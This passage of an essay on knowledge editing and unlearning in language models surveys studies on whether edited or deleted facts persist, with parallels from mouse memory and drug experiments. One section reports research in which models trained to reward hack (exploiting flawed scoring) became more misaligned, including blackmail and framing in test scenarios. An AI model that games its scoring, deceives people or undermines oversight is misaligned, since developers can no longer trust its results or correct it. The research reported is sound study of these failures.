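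The probabilities behind the written answers gave no warning. For an edited question *x*, Gu and colleagues compared the edited model's probabilities for the new and old answers:

$$\Delta = \log P(\text{new} \mid x) - \log P(\text{old} \mid x)$$

With RLEdit the average was 8.17, which in natural logarithms means the new answer was typically about 3,500 times as probable as the old one. Yet when the same model was given both answers as options, it chose the new one less than half the time. An editing method could therefore score very well on CounterFact's comparison of probabilities and still fail this simple test.

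Gu and colleagues treat the model's choice between options as better evidence of its beliefs than its written answer. This is debatable, because both are responses to a prompt. RLEdit may have installed the new fact in a form that works only for questions worded like those in the edit, just as some edits to athletes' sports failed when the format changed. In that case the model has conflicting dispositions, and there is no particular reason to count the choice as its real belief.

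Passing the multiple-choice test isn't enough for belief either. Models edited with AlphaEdit passed it, but in the belief-depth experiments they rarely used the implanted claim. The two studies used different models, and the multiple-choice study dealt with short facts, which suit AlphaEdit, so the method may be able to implant simple beliefs but not complicated ones.

A passage supporting the old answer also reduced how often the AlphaEdit model chose the new one, from 79.4% to 5.9%. But the simulated web searches had shown that models will also abandon genuine knowledge when they read a confident passage against it, so this isn't clear evidence that the edited beliefs are shallow.

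Repeated editing had a more lasting effect. After teaching the AlphaEdit model the 1,000 facts, the researchers taught it contradictory answers, which it chose 56.6% of the time. When they taught it the original facts again, it chose them 56.8% of the time, down from 79.4% the first time.

### A belief that didn't shape later learning

A belief normally affects what someone learns next. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this with a claim about reward hacking, or getting a high score in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Earlier researchers had found that models that learn to reward hack can become broadly misaligned, deceiving people or undermining oversight in situations unrelated to the original tasks. They had also found a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt presents reward hacking as acceptable. The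 model still learns to reward hack, but the bad behaviour spreads much less.

Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether a model that already believed reward hacking was acceptable would be protected without the prompt. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix flaws. They ran 11 evaluations, most of them adapted from the belief-depth tests. In every group of tests, the trained model expressed the belief much more often than the original model, including in debates and when told to doubt itself. It also judged examples of reward hacking more favourably, even when they were its own.

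Next, they trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding problems with flawed scoring, until it exploited the flaws almost every time. They measured misalignment as the average of ten scores. Eight came from an automated audit of how the model behaved in conversations, and two came from office scenarios in which it could blackmail someone or frame a colleague.

The implanted belief didn't protect the model. Final scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs with SDF, and from 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without SDF or an inoculation prompt. Only one of the 126 ways to divide the nine runs into groups of four and five gives a difference this large, so the probability of getting it by chance is about 0.008. Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to exploit the flaws.

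Some of the gap was there before the reinforcement learning. SDF alone raised the score in the blackmail scenario from about 0 to about 0.9, for reasons that Jose and Stastny don't fully understand. When that scenario is excluded from the score, the later training raised the SDF model's score by 0.134 (from 0.298 to 0.432) and the original model's by 0.033 (from 0.265 to 0.298). So the SDF model learned more misalignment from the same kind of training, and the blackmail scenario doesn't account for the whole gap.

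SDF could influence later learning in a different case. Jose and Stastny trained another model on about 19,000 documents saying that systems prone to reward hacking tend to prefer consequentialist ethics, the view that only outcomes matter morally. Reward hacking does not make the original model more consequentialist. After this model learned to reward hack through reinforcement learning, it gave consequentialist reasons for its moral judgements more often than it had before, and much more often than the original model did with or without the same training. The researchers cite similar work in which documents linked certain cheese preferences to pro-American values, and training a model in one then produced the other.

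They conclude that, at the scale they tested, SDF can install a new association but can't override an existing one of comparable depth. The original training had presumably linked reward hacking with bad behaviour in many texts, and 200 million tokens of synthetic documents may be too few to outweigh them. The documents may even have strengthened the link. One sample essay opens with a well-known case of reward hacking as a warning about AI before presenting it as useful. Text like this mentions reward hacking and misalignment together, even though it argues against the connection.

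The experiment used one model and one training environment, and a larger or more specific set of documents might have worked better. The documents may also have described different behaviour from what the model later learned. The sample essay praises systems that find loopholes and tell their developers, whereas the later training rewarded exploiting flaws whether or not the model reported them. A model that believed the essay could still have regarded its own conduct as dishonest. However, the SDF model's favourable view of its own reward hacking counts against this explanation.

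### Is later learning a fair test of belief?

The test has an advantage over asking questions, because a model can't pass it just by learning the right things to say. Belief has a similar effect in people. An employee who takes a shortcut every day may find other rules easier to break if he thinks the shortcut is forbidden, but if he thinks it is officially approved, he can take it without coming to see himself as a rule-breaker.

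But reinforcement learning strengthens whatever produced the rewarded output, along with anything connected to it in the network, regardless of what the model believes. A model could therefore fail the test despite holding the belief, just as someone who believes that gossip is harmless might still become unkind through practice. A model could also pass without holding the belief. An inoculation prompt is present throughout the training, so the model may learn to exploit flaws only when it has such an instruction. One of the two prompts that Jose and Stastny used didn't mention alignment and stated only that the goal was to pass the grading script.

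This may explain why the two ways of testing belief rank the methods differently. In the experiments on belief depth, claims from a prompt were shallower than claims from SDF, because models gave them up under pressure. In the experiment on later learning, a prompt protected the model and SDF didn't. If both tests measured the same property, they should have ranked the methods the same way.

A fairer version for ordinary facts would use later text whose meaning depends on the edit. A researcher could edit the model to locate the Space Needle in Paris, then train it on reports that the city where the Space Needle stands has opened a new tram line, without naming the city. If the model later placed the new tram line in Paris, it would have used the edited location to interpret the reports. The researcher could run the same test on landmarks whose locations the model learned in its original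 training, to measure how often genuine beliefs pass.

The most plausible reading of the reward-hacking case is that the model acquired the new belief and kept an older association that conflicts with it. People are often in this state, as when someone knows that a particular dog is harmless but still flinches when it barks. Calling the belief shallow is reasonable if depth includes changing such associations, but that standard is stricter than the one the belief-depth tests apply, and many human beliefs would fail it.

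## Is the old fact removed or only overridden?

The model in the reward-hacking experiments seems to have kept its old association alongside the new belief, and something similar could happen with a simple fact. When an edit makes a model answer "Paris", there are three possibilities for its old link between the Space Needle and Seattle:

| The old fact is | Seen from outside | Seen from inside |
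| --- | --- | --- |
| Gone | No rewording brings "Seattle" back, and the model relearns it no faster than a model that never knew it | Nothing in the weights or hidden states favours Seattle over other cities |
| Present but unused | "Seattle" returns after a rewording or some unrelated training | Hidden states still carry "Seattle", but later layers don't turn it into an answer |
| Masked by a stronger new fact | "Seattle" returns when something weakens the signal for "Paris" | Both signals are there, and removing the new one restores the old answer |

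Only the first is deletion. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define it exactly. Take a question with two plausible answers, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let *Y* be the right answer, *θ* the trained weights and *U* the procedure that is supposed to remove the fact. Removal is complete if

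$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, someone who studied the weights afterwards could only guess the year. If both years were equally likely to begin with, and some method could read the right one from the weights 90% of the time, at least 0.53 of the original 1 bit of information would remain.

Nobody can try every way of reading a network's weights, so researchers test whether the old fact remains after an edit by trying to recover it. If they recover it without supplying the answer, it was still there, but a failed attempt may only mean that they used the wrong method.

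### Traces of deleted facts

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, provided some of the early evidence that deleted facts can sometimes be recovered. They used ROME and similar methods to delete single facts from models such as GPT-J, then tried to recover them. They counted an attempt as successful if the deleted answer was among 20 candidates, since someone looking for a private phone number could try all 20. Candidates taken from the middle layers' hidden states included the deleted answer 38% of the time, and candidates taken from the model's answers to reworded questions included it 29% of the time.

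A list of 20 candidate cities will sometimes include the right one by luck. But when the researchers changed the edit to also remove the answer from the middle hidden states, not just the output, recovery from hidden states fell from 38% to 2.4%. So the original edits had left something in the hidden states that a better edit could remove. This defence did less well against recovery methods it wasn't designed for, and training on reworded questions didn't prevent recovery by rewording unless the edit was strong enough to damage other knowledge.

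In newer models, the old answer can return in ordinary output. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, put a short text that mentioned the old answer before the test prompt. For example, they asked whether Joe Biden was the US president before testing an edit that had replaced him with Donald Trump. Llama 3 8B, edited with AlphaEdit, went back to the old answer in 35% of cases after a question like this and in 73% after a Wikipedia summary about the old answer. These rates don't apply to edits in general, because the researchers kept only cases where at least one of three other editing methods had already failed in this way.

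Xie and colleagues traced the effect partly to a few attention heads in the later layers. When they switched those heads off in a model edited with ROME, the average probability of the old answer fell from 57% to 36%, and that of the new answer rose from 16% to 21%. The network may have a second route to the old fact, which the edit to the MLP did not change. However, the heads may only have been copying a name that had just appeared in the prompt. A text that mentioned a third person would help to separate these explanations, since a model that only copies should name that person.

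### Reversing an edit from the weights alone

A stronger test gives the model no hint of the old answer. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wanted to protect users against models secretly edited to spread misinformation. They assumed the defender has the edited model but not the original version of the edited matrix, and knows nothing about the changed fact.

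Their method of reversal relies on a standard result, that any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces which can be put in order of size:

$$W' = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

ROME's edit is a large rank-one matrix. In GPT-2 XL, the largest component of the edited weight matrix pointed in almost the same direction as the edit (cosine similarity 0.98), so Youssef and colleagues removed the largest few components and kept the rest.

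Suppose the original matrix is the identity and the edit adds 9 to its first entry. Dropping the largest piece gives

$$\begin{bmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The edit is gone, but so is whatever the original matrix did in that direction. The loss is half the matrix in this example, but only one direction out of more than a thousand in a real model, so it may hardly matter there.

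They also trained part of each model to name the new answer from the edited matrix alone. These are the results for single ROME edits, using the number of dropped pieces that worked best for each model:

| Model | New answer identified from the weights | Original output restored | New answer still given after reversal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 99% | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-J | 98% | 80% | 2% |
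| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 96% | 80% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 91% | 63% | 26% |

When the researchers dropped no pieces of the matrix, the models gave the original output less than 1% of the time. Reversing the edits did not further lower Llama 3's scores on six general language tasks. Dropping pieces also changed a model's completions of unrelated Wikipedia text more often if the matrix had been edited, so this can help detect edits.

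An output counted as restored if the next token matched, which is a loose standard. One model originally gave Canada as the musician Doug Paisley's country of citizenship, but after reversal it gave the United States. Still, dropping pieces of a matrix can't add the information that a particular army has its headquarters in Athens, so if the model gives that answer again, the information must have survived the edit.

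These results help settle whether an edit replaces the old association or overrides it, which ROME's scores on CounterFact left open. At least for single edits, the old association is mostly overridden. Its survival doesn't show that it was in the edited matrix, because other layers might have supplied it. The results also suggest that an edited fact is stored in an unusual way. ROME writes it strongly enough to stand out from everything around it, whereas none of the facts the model learned dominates a matrix.

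### Bringing facts back by retraining

Researchers often test unlearning by training the model a little more. But if they retrain it on the deleted fact, they may only be teaching it that fact again. Deeb and Roger avoided this by dividing the facts into two groups, neither of which can be inferred from the other. They applied an unlearning method to both groups, retrained the model on one and tested it on the other.

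The facts included the years of major events in the twentieth century and answers to questions on academic subjects. They tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. One trains the model away from the facts, another disrupts its activations when the topic comes up, and the third trains it on wrong answers. They then retrained each resulting model on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on 157 others. On facts from the model's original training, the retrained models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

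Some of that accuracy comes from guessing. If the original model scored 80% (an invented figure) on four-option questions, 88% of that score would be about 70%. Guessing alone would score 25%. Subtracting this from both scores leaves 45 points out of 55, so the model would still have recovered about 82% of its advantage over guessing.

Two checks support the method. The first used invented people's birthdays. A model that had never learned any of them scored at most 31.2% on some of them after training on the others, so the training did little to improve its guesses. For the second, the researchers built a model that they knew would still contain the facts after unlearning. They trained only the first half of its layers on birthdays, then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of the birthdays raised accuracy on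 the others to 83%.

The main evidence that unlearning can remove facts also comes from the birthdays. When Deeb and Roger taught a model these facts by ordinary fine-tuning and then removed them, two of the three unlearning methods left less than 35% of the accuracy recoverable, which is hardly more than guessing. So a fact that a model learned late may be easier to remove than one from its original training. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, but they tested only one set of fine-tuned facts. Their test could also miss facts that are hidden separately in different layers.

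Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training a model on unrelated text can bring back facts it had supposedly unlearned. For two unlearning methods, this training almost completely restored the models' performance. Since the text didn't contain the facts, they must still have been stored in the models.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify forgetting by whether retraining can reverse it and whether it damages other knowledge. After a single request to forget some material, forgetting was usually reversible and did limited damage. With one method, accuracy on the material fell from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on how strongly the method was applied, and returned to about 77% after one round of retraining. Because that round used the forgotten material itself, the recovery is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge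 than Deeb and Roger's test. Retraining on other text also raised accuracy, but more slowly.

After many requests to forget material, some models lost nearly all their abilities. Brief retraining restored everything in some of these cases, so even a complete collapse in a model's answers doesn't prove that its knowledge is gone. In other cases the loss was permanent. Xu and colleagues found one case in which a model seemed to have permanently lost only the material it was supposed to forget.

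### Models that never learned the material

The closest we can get to a network that lacks a given content is one trained on text that never contained it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data from which they had filtered out documents about potentially dangerous biology. They tested the models with questions about related but harmless biology. In the strictest format, where the models couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering didn't affect their general abilities.

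The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing subject. The models still resisted learning it after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text was a more useful test of deletion, because it can bring back suppressed knowledge but not knowledge that a model never had. This training quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a trained model's processing of a chosen subject, but it didn't improve the filtered models' answers about the missing biology.

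The researchers also gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer. The models could generally use it, so filtering had kept out the content but not the mechanism for using it. The passage helped much less when the researchers added circuit breaking to these models, because circuit breaking interfered with the mechanism as well.

It is easier to exclude a fact before training than to remove it afterward, because the information starts out in separate documents and a developer can leave one out without affecting the others. Training spreads that information across weights that also serve other purposes, and the model may learn several ways to retrieve the same fact. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, true removal often requires changing all of a model's parameters, which takes a lot of computation and may make the model less useful.

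The way researchers train models to forget probably makes this harder. If the training penalizes only the old answer, the penalty stops once the model no longer gives that answer, and a small change near the output may be enough to achieve that. The training then does nothing to remove what the earlier layers still hold. The drop from 38% to 2.4% when Patil and colleagues also targeted hidden states fits this explanation.

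Filtering can keep out a subject, but keeping out a single well-known fact would be much harder, since a model could work out where the Space Needle is from a description of Seattle's skyline. Even for one area of biology, the stricter of the two filters removed more than 8% of the documents. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering suits precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents, not general tendencies such as rudeness. They found no convincing benefit from adding documents with false biology to the filtered data.

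### Is forgetting always suppression?

*A Philosophy of Model Editing* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) argues that forgetting in a neural network is closer to suppression than to deletion, because the network encodes each fact redundantly across many layers and one update rarely blocks every path to it. The old fact can therefore come back after an edit, and forgetting only makes its return less likely.

The post reports no experiments, but experiments on current methods mostly support its argument. Reversing a ROME edit usually restores the old output, and most unlearning methods leave facts from the original training recoverable. The exceptions are the results on fine-tuned birthdays and the one apparently permanent case reported by Xu and colleagues. Redundancy makes deletion difficult but not impossible, since a method that reached every copy of a fact would delete it.

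Some of the evidence for suppression is weaker than it looks. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers meant to forget one category, such as birds. They took the internal features the original model used to recognize birds, strengthened them and inserted them into the unlearned model. With most methods, that model could then recognize birds again, often more than 90% of the time. Jang and colleagues conclude that these methods only suppress what a model knows.

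But the same thing happened when a general-purpose image model was retrained without any bird pictures: it reached 99.6%. The researchers think it had kept features from its earlier training. Or the test itself may have supplied the missing content, so that the model only needed working machinery to read it. The one method that always scored zero resets whole layers, which may have destroyed that machinery instead of the content. A test of deletion has to leave out the old answer, as Deeb and Roger's does.

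How much the difference matters depends on why someone wants the fact gone. A developer correcting an outdated address needs the model to give the new one reliably, but can tolerate a trace of the old one if it stays unused. A person who asks a company to remove their home address needs it gone from the weights, because anyone who can download them might be able to recover the address by retraining the model.

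## What edits can show about content and its physical basis

Researchers often infer how a network holds a fact from whether they managed to edit it. Each inference depends on a premise about how editing works, and when the inference is wrong, it is usually because that premise is false.

### When an edit works cleanly

One common argument starts from a success:

- A researcher changed one part of a network, and only the model's answers about the Space Needle's location changed.
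- If changing a part alters one content and nothing else, that part carried the content.
- So the part was the vehicle of the model's belief that the Space Needle is in Seattle.

An edit can change a model's answer without erasing the information behind the old one. Someone who tapes a new timetable over the old one at a bus stop changes what passengers believe about the 8.15 bus, but the old timetable is still there underneath. ROME's edits seem to work similarly, since reversing them usually brings back the old answer.

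Even an edit with all the right consequences may reveal little about the model's mechanism. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, discuss Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of each square from its activations. When they edited the activations to flip one square, the model predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. Later work found that the model tracked the board by combining many local rules of thumb, some of which conflicted, rather than by following a single consistent procedure.

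Millière and Buckner also explain what it takes for an internal state to represent something. The state must reliably carry information about the thing, which probes can test, and the system must use that information, which interventions can test. A state that passes both tests could still be only a link in a causal chain, because a representation must also be capable of being wrong. Calling a state wrong requires a standard for what it is supposed to track. On many theories, this standard comes from a history of selection, such as training.

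Given such a standard, researchers can study the model's own mistakes. Suppose an unedited model places the Atomium, a landmark in Brussels, in Amsterdam. If a probe decodes "Amsterdam" from a hidden state, and shifting that state towards "Brussels" corrects the answer, a false representation probably caused the mistake. Correcting the mistake would give better evidence about which of the network's own states carry content than inserting a falsehood would, because the network already had the value being corrected.

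### When an edit fails

The opposite argument is that a fact has no separate vehicle if trying to change it damages other facts or has no useful effect. This assumes that the edit would have succeeded if the fact had one, but the editing tool may be too crude. ROME's sudden collapses, for example, came largely from an inconsistency in its code.

How much a failure tells us depends on how often the tool would succeed if there were a separate vehicle. By Bayes' rule,

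$$P(\text{separate} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{P(\text{failure} \mid \text{separate})\,P(\text{separate})}{P(\text{failure})}$$

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance of a separate vehicle, and the tool works 30% of the time if there is one and 5% of the time if there isn't (invented figures). If the tool fails, the probability falls only to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.95), or about 42%. If the tool worked 90% of the time on separate vehicles, the same failure would lower the probability to about 10%.

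Researchers rarely know these rates for real facts, but they could estimate them with a test model like LACUNA's by counting how often an editor changes one planted fact alone. Until someone does this for a given editor, that editor's failures are weak evidence for the pattern view.

### When the same edit works in many places

ROME can make GPT-J give a new answer by editing almost any layer. The network might hold several copies of the old fact, so a fact with its own physical vehicle could be editable in more than one place. The edits therefore don't show that the old fact has no location.

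A model might also store a fact in parts. For example, a machine could store the number 12 as 5 in one register and 7 in another, and add them when someone asks for the number. Adding 3 to either register changes the answer to 15, even though neither register holds 12. The number still has a vehicle, the pair of registers, and someone can change that number without changing any other.

Removing parts can distinguish these arrangements when adding to them can't. If the machine has two copies of 12 and someone erases one, it can still answer 12. If it has shares of 5 and 7 and someone erases the 5, it answers 7. Language models show signs of both arrangements. The two routes to a fine-tuned fact behave somewhat like copies, since one was sometimes enough. The MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL's middle layers behave more like shares, since researchers had to restore several together to have much effect.

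### Three meanings of "separate"

Suppose a computer has scattered the bits of a letter across its disk, like the sentence in the word processor. It is useful to keep three properties apart:

- **Separable in description.** Someone can state what the letter says without mentioning the other files.
- **Separable by intervention.** Someone can change what the letter says and leave the other files the same.
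- **Physically separate.** The letter has a region of the disk to itself.

The scattered letter has the first two properties but not the last, although none of its bits encode any other letter. In a compressed archive, letters can share bits, because the archive may save space by encoding a paragraph in one letter as a reference to the same paragraph in an earlier letter. A user with the right program can still change a single letter, but the program may have to rewrite bytes that also encode others. Someone who altered those bytes by hand would probably garble several letters. Whether a content is separable by intervention therefore depends on the available tools.

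Networks resemble the archive more than the scattered letter, because the same weights serve many facts. The ICLR Blogposts essay on editing observes that a network has no specific spot for the Eiffel Tower's location, and it sums up its position as "A fact is not stored; it is enacted." The lack of a specific spot rules out physical separateness, but the network could still store the fact, just as the archive stores a letter without a specific spot for it. The essay also recommends edits that change a belief without changing the model's worldview, which is possible only if interventions can separate beliefs to some degree.

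### Making mice fear a harmless place

Neuroscientists have implanted memories in mice by activating chosen cells. In the best-known experiment, Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (*Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, 2013) used mice whose recently active neurons produce a light-sensitive protein unless their food contains the drug doxycycline. The researchers could label the cells active during a short period by withholding the drug for that time.

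They first let each mouse explore a box, A, while it was off the drug. This labelled the cells that responded to A in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. The next day, with the mouse back on the drug, they gave it foot shocks in a different box, B, while reactivating the labelled cells with pulses of blue light. They then measured how much the mouse froze, a normal fear response, in A and in a new box, C.

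The mice froze more in A than they had before, although they had never received a shock there, and their freezing in C stayed at the background level. Mice that had the same training but lacked the light-sensitive protein did not fear A. In another experiment, the mice had visited both A and C before the shocks, and they still feared only A. When the researchers labelled the cells for C instead, the mice feared C and not A. Other mice received shocks elsewhere while the researchers reactivated the cells for one chamber, and they later avoided that chamber, so the effect wasn't limited to freezing.

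The false memory also interfered with the real one. In B, where the shocks had taken place, mice shocked with the light on froze less than mice shocked without it. Many edits to networks also have effects beyond their target.

The same procedure failed in CA1, another part of the hippocampus. The two boxes activated more of the same cells there (an overlap of about 30%, compared with about 1% in the dentate gyrus). Ramirez and colleagues suggest that CA1 may rely more on when its cells fire than on which ones do. If so, reactivating the right cells at the wrong times wouldn't reproduce the memory, and the procedure would fail even if CA1 represents places.

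An earlier group had reactivated cells throughout the forebrain for much longer. Their mice formed a blended memory, which they could recall only when features of both boxes were present. Ramirez and colleagues attribute the difference to the precision of their own method, which activated a small group of cells for a few minutes. This may be why the real and false memories stayed distinct.

### A memory without the experience

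Ramirez's mice had really visited box A and received shocks. Vetere, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Memory formation in the absence of experience*, replaced both parts of the experience with light. They used M72, one of many small clusters in a mouse's smell system that respond to particular odours. The odour acetophenone activates M72 and some other clusters, while carvone activates other clusters but not M72.

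The researchers first replaced only the odour, pairing light on M72 with a foot shock ten times. A day later, they put the mice in a box with acetophenone on one side and carvone on the other. The 18 mice that had received the light and shock together avoided acetophenone, a smell they had never encountered. Mice that had received only the light, or the light and shock at separate times, didn't avoid it.

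Next, they replaced the shock with light on a pathway into the ventral tegmental area, a brain region involved in motivation. The mice learned to avoid the odour when the light targeted one pathway and to prefer it when the light targeted another. So the researchers could choose both the odour and whether the mice would treat it as good or bad.

Vetere and colleagues could block the expression of either the artificial memory or a real one by suppressing the basolateral amygdala, so the two relied on some of the same machinery. They also compared activity in 18 brain regions during recall, and the patterns for artificial and real memories had a correlation of 0.77. But the correlation was 0.80 in mice that had received only the odour or the light and had learned no association. Most of the similarity is therefore probably unrelated to the memory, and the amygdala result is better evidence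 of shared machinery.

Both groups chose which cells to activate and let the brain's own learning mechanism form the link. Neither calculated changes to the connections between cells, whereas ROME calculates changes to a model's weights. Activating chosen cells is like activation steering, and letting the brain form the link is like training. Dennett's surgeon, by contrast, wires the belief into Tom directly.

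The experiments also didn't find what physically carries the new association. The labelled cells in Ramirez's mice stood for box A, so they were more like a network's representation of France than a belief about France. A recent mouse study, *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning* (2026), labelled cells at different moments of a single fear lesson. Reactivating cells labelled during the shock or freezing made the mice freeze, but reactivating cells labelled just before the shock did not. Different cells may therefore carry different parts of one memory.

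### How far is this from a belief?

A mouse that freezes in box A might represent that a shock happened there, that one is about to happen, or that the place is dangerous. It might represent no claim if the sight of the box simply triggers fear. Freezing is consistent with all of these possibilities, and nobody can question the mouse to distinguish them, the way Tom's friend questions him in the bar.

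An association links two items, but a proposition also specifies how they are related. "Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul loves Jerry" link the same people but mean different things. A thinker can also deny a proposition, suppose it for the sake of argument, or combine it with another to reach a conclusion. Millière and Buckner describe a similar contrast between two kinds of processing. Continuing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on those particular words, whereas a logical rule such as modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q) works whatever P and Q are about.

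Nothing in the mouse experiments requires processing of the second kind. A more demanding test could use a corridor that a mouse already knew led only to box A. If the mouse began to avoid the corridor after the false memory formed, the memory would have had something like a ripple effect. The evidence is also narrow because, according to the review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026), the main discoveries about how such cells work come almost entirely from unpleasant memories. Memories of neutral facts, such as the location of a tower, might work differently.

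Language models are closer to having propositions. Millière and Buckner report that some models use distinct vectors to keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity. They also describe a transformer trained on simple programs, which learned to follow a chain of variable assignments regardless of the values. But content and mechanism are not fully independent, even in reasoning. Models can develop a general circuit for syllogisms, but their knowledge of the world can override it. Similarly, people are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion. Editing a fact might therefore change which arguments a model accepts, even if the edit doesn't alter the reasoning circuit.

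### Weakening a memory without changing what it says

Some drugs may change how strongly a memory affects someone without changing its content. In *Beyond extinction*, Kindt, Soeter and Vervliet (2009) taught 60 people to fear a picture of a spider by pairing it with a shock. The next day, 20 of them took propranolol, which blocks some effects of stress hormones, before seeing the picture again. Another 20 took a placebo before seeing it, and the remaining 20 took propranolol without seeing it.

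On the third day, the researchers played sudden loud noises and measured how hard people blinked, because frightened people blink harder. The placebo group and the people who had taken propranolol without seeing the shock picture still blinked harder when that picture was on the screen than when a control picture was. The group that had taken propranolol and seen the picture no longer showed a difference, even after further shocks, but still expected a shock after the picture as much as the placebo group did.

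If the effect is real, the drug had a narrow effect despite acting broadly, because recalling the memory made it vulnerable. The result also depended on the measure. A researcher who recorded only blinks would have thought the memory was gone, even though participants' expectations hadn't changed. Kindt and colleagues couldn't tell whether the drug had erased the fear memory or only made it inaccessible, a problem that also affects tests of unlearning.

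Other studies have failed to reproduce the effect. *Noradrenergic blockade of memory reconsolidation* reports that the researchers' own group tried the procedure again with 44 people, and propranolol didn't reduce the fear response. *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression* (2019) lists many human studies that did find weaker emotional responses while knowledge stayed intact, along with two exceptions.

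The results in rats are less encouraging. *Lack of drug-induced post-retrieval amnesia for auditory fear memories in rats* (Luyten, Schnell and colleagues, 2021) reports seven experiments with propranolol and three other drugs, including an exact replication of an earlier study. None of the drugs weakened the memory, and a combined analysis favoured no effect by about ten to one. The drugs had other measurable effects, so inactive doses probably don't explain the result.

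*Reactivation-Dependent Amnesia for Contextual Fear Memories* (Schroyens, Sigwald and colleagues, 2021) describes seven attempts to replicate studies of another drug, midazolam. Only two worked, both by the original experimenter in the original laboratory. The same experimenter failed twice elsewhere, and a different one failed in the original laboratory. The paper also reports statistical signs that journals had published too few negative results. Separating fear from knowledge is therefore a real possibility in people, but not an established way to edit a memory.

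### How modular are a language model's beliefs?

According to Ramsey and colleagues, common sense treats each belief as a discrete item with its own meaning and causal role. Current language models meet each of these conditions to some degree.

Individual beliefs are easier to add to a language model than to remove. ALOE could add many facts with very little effect on unrelated answers. Making a model lose only one fact, as a person might forget about their keys, is much harder because most unlearning methods leave the fact recoverable.

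It is harder to judge whether the model's states have determinate meanings. Smolin and Wilder could predict the choices of capable models fairly well from an inferred degree of belief, so attributing contents to these models is useful. But edited models sometimes write one answer and choose another, and then no single attribution fits. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street that all the usual ways of measuring a model's confidence are unreliable: asking the model, comparing its repeated answers and reading off its output probabilities. Output probabilities, for example, measure how likely a word is, which may differ from how confident the model is in a claim.

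A more basic question is what would make an edited state false. Learning to predict text seems to select for states that track words rather than the world. Mollo and Millière have argued that later training on human preferences can select for states that help the model give accurate answers, giving them the function of tracking the world. ROME's edit wasn't selected in this way, but it might inherit the function of the state it replaces or get one from the editor's intentions. If neither is true, the edit makes the model output "Paris" without making it misrepresent where the Space Needle is.

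The evidence for the last condition, a causal role of its own, is most direct for concepts. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the middle of a run often changed the answer in the expected way. A test for whole beliefs could follow the Clouseau example. Suppose a man claims that last Tuesday he went up the Space Needle and then walked to the Louvre. A model could conclude that he is lying because the Space Needle is in Seattle, or because the Louvre is closed on Tuesdays.

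Removing either fact might not change the conclusion, since the other would still support it. Researchers would have to find which fact was active in that particular run, then change it to see whether the later steps depended on it. The model's written explanation wouldn't establish which fact it used. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the content and validity of written reasoning can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the final answer is right.

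Suppose the experiment showed that the model had used the Space Needle's location and not the museum's opening hours. Defenders of the storage view would take this as evidence of a discrete stored item. On the state view, the result would show only an active judgement, and the standing belief might still be mixed with many others in the weights. Defenders of the learning view would want to repeat the experiment with one fact inserted by ROME and another taught through documents, and they would expect the model to use only the taught fact reliably.

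Someone who holds the pattern view could accept that the item caused the answer and still deny that the item was the belief, because another network might behave exactly the same way without any such item. Further experiments could settle the dispute over how facts have to enter the network, but not this last disagreement, which is about what a belief is.
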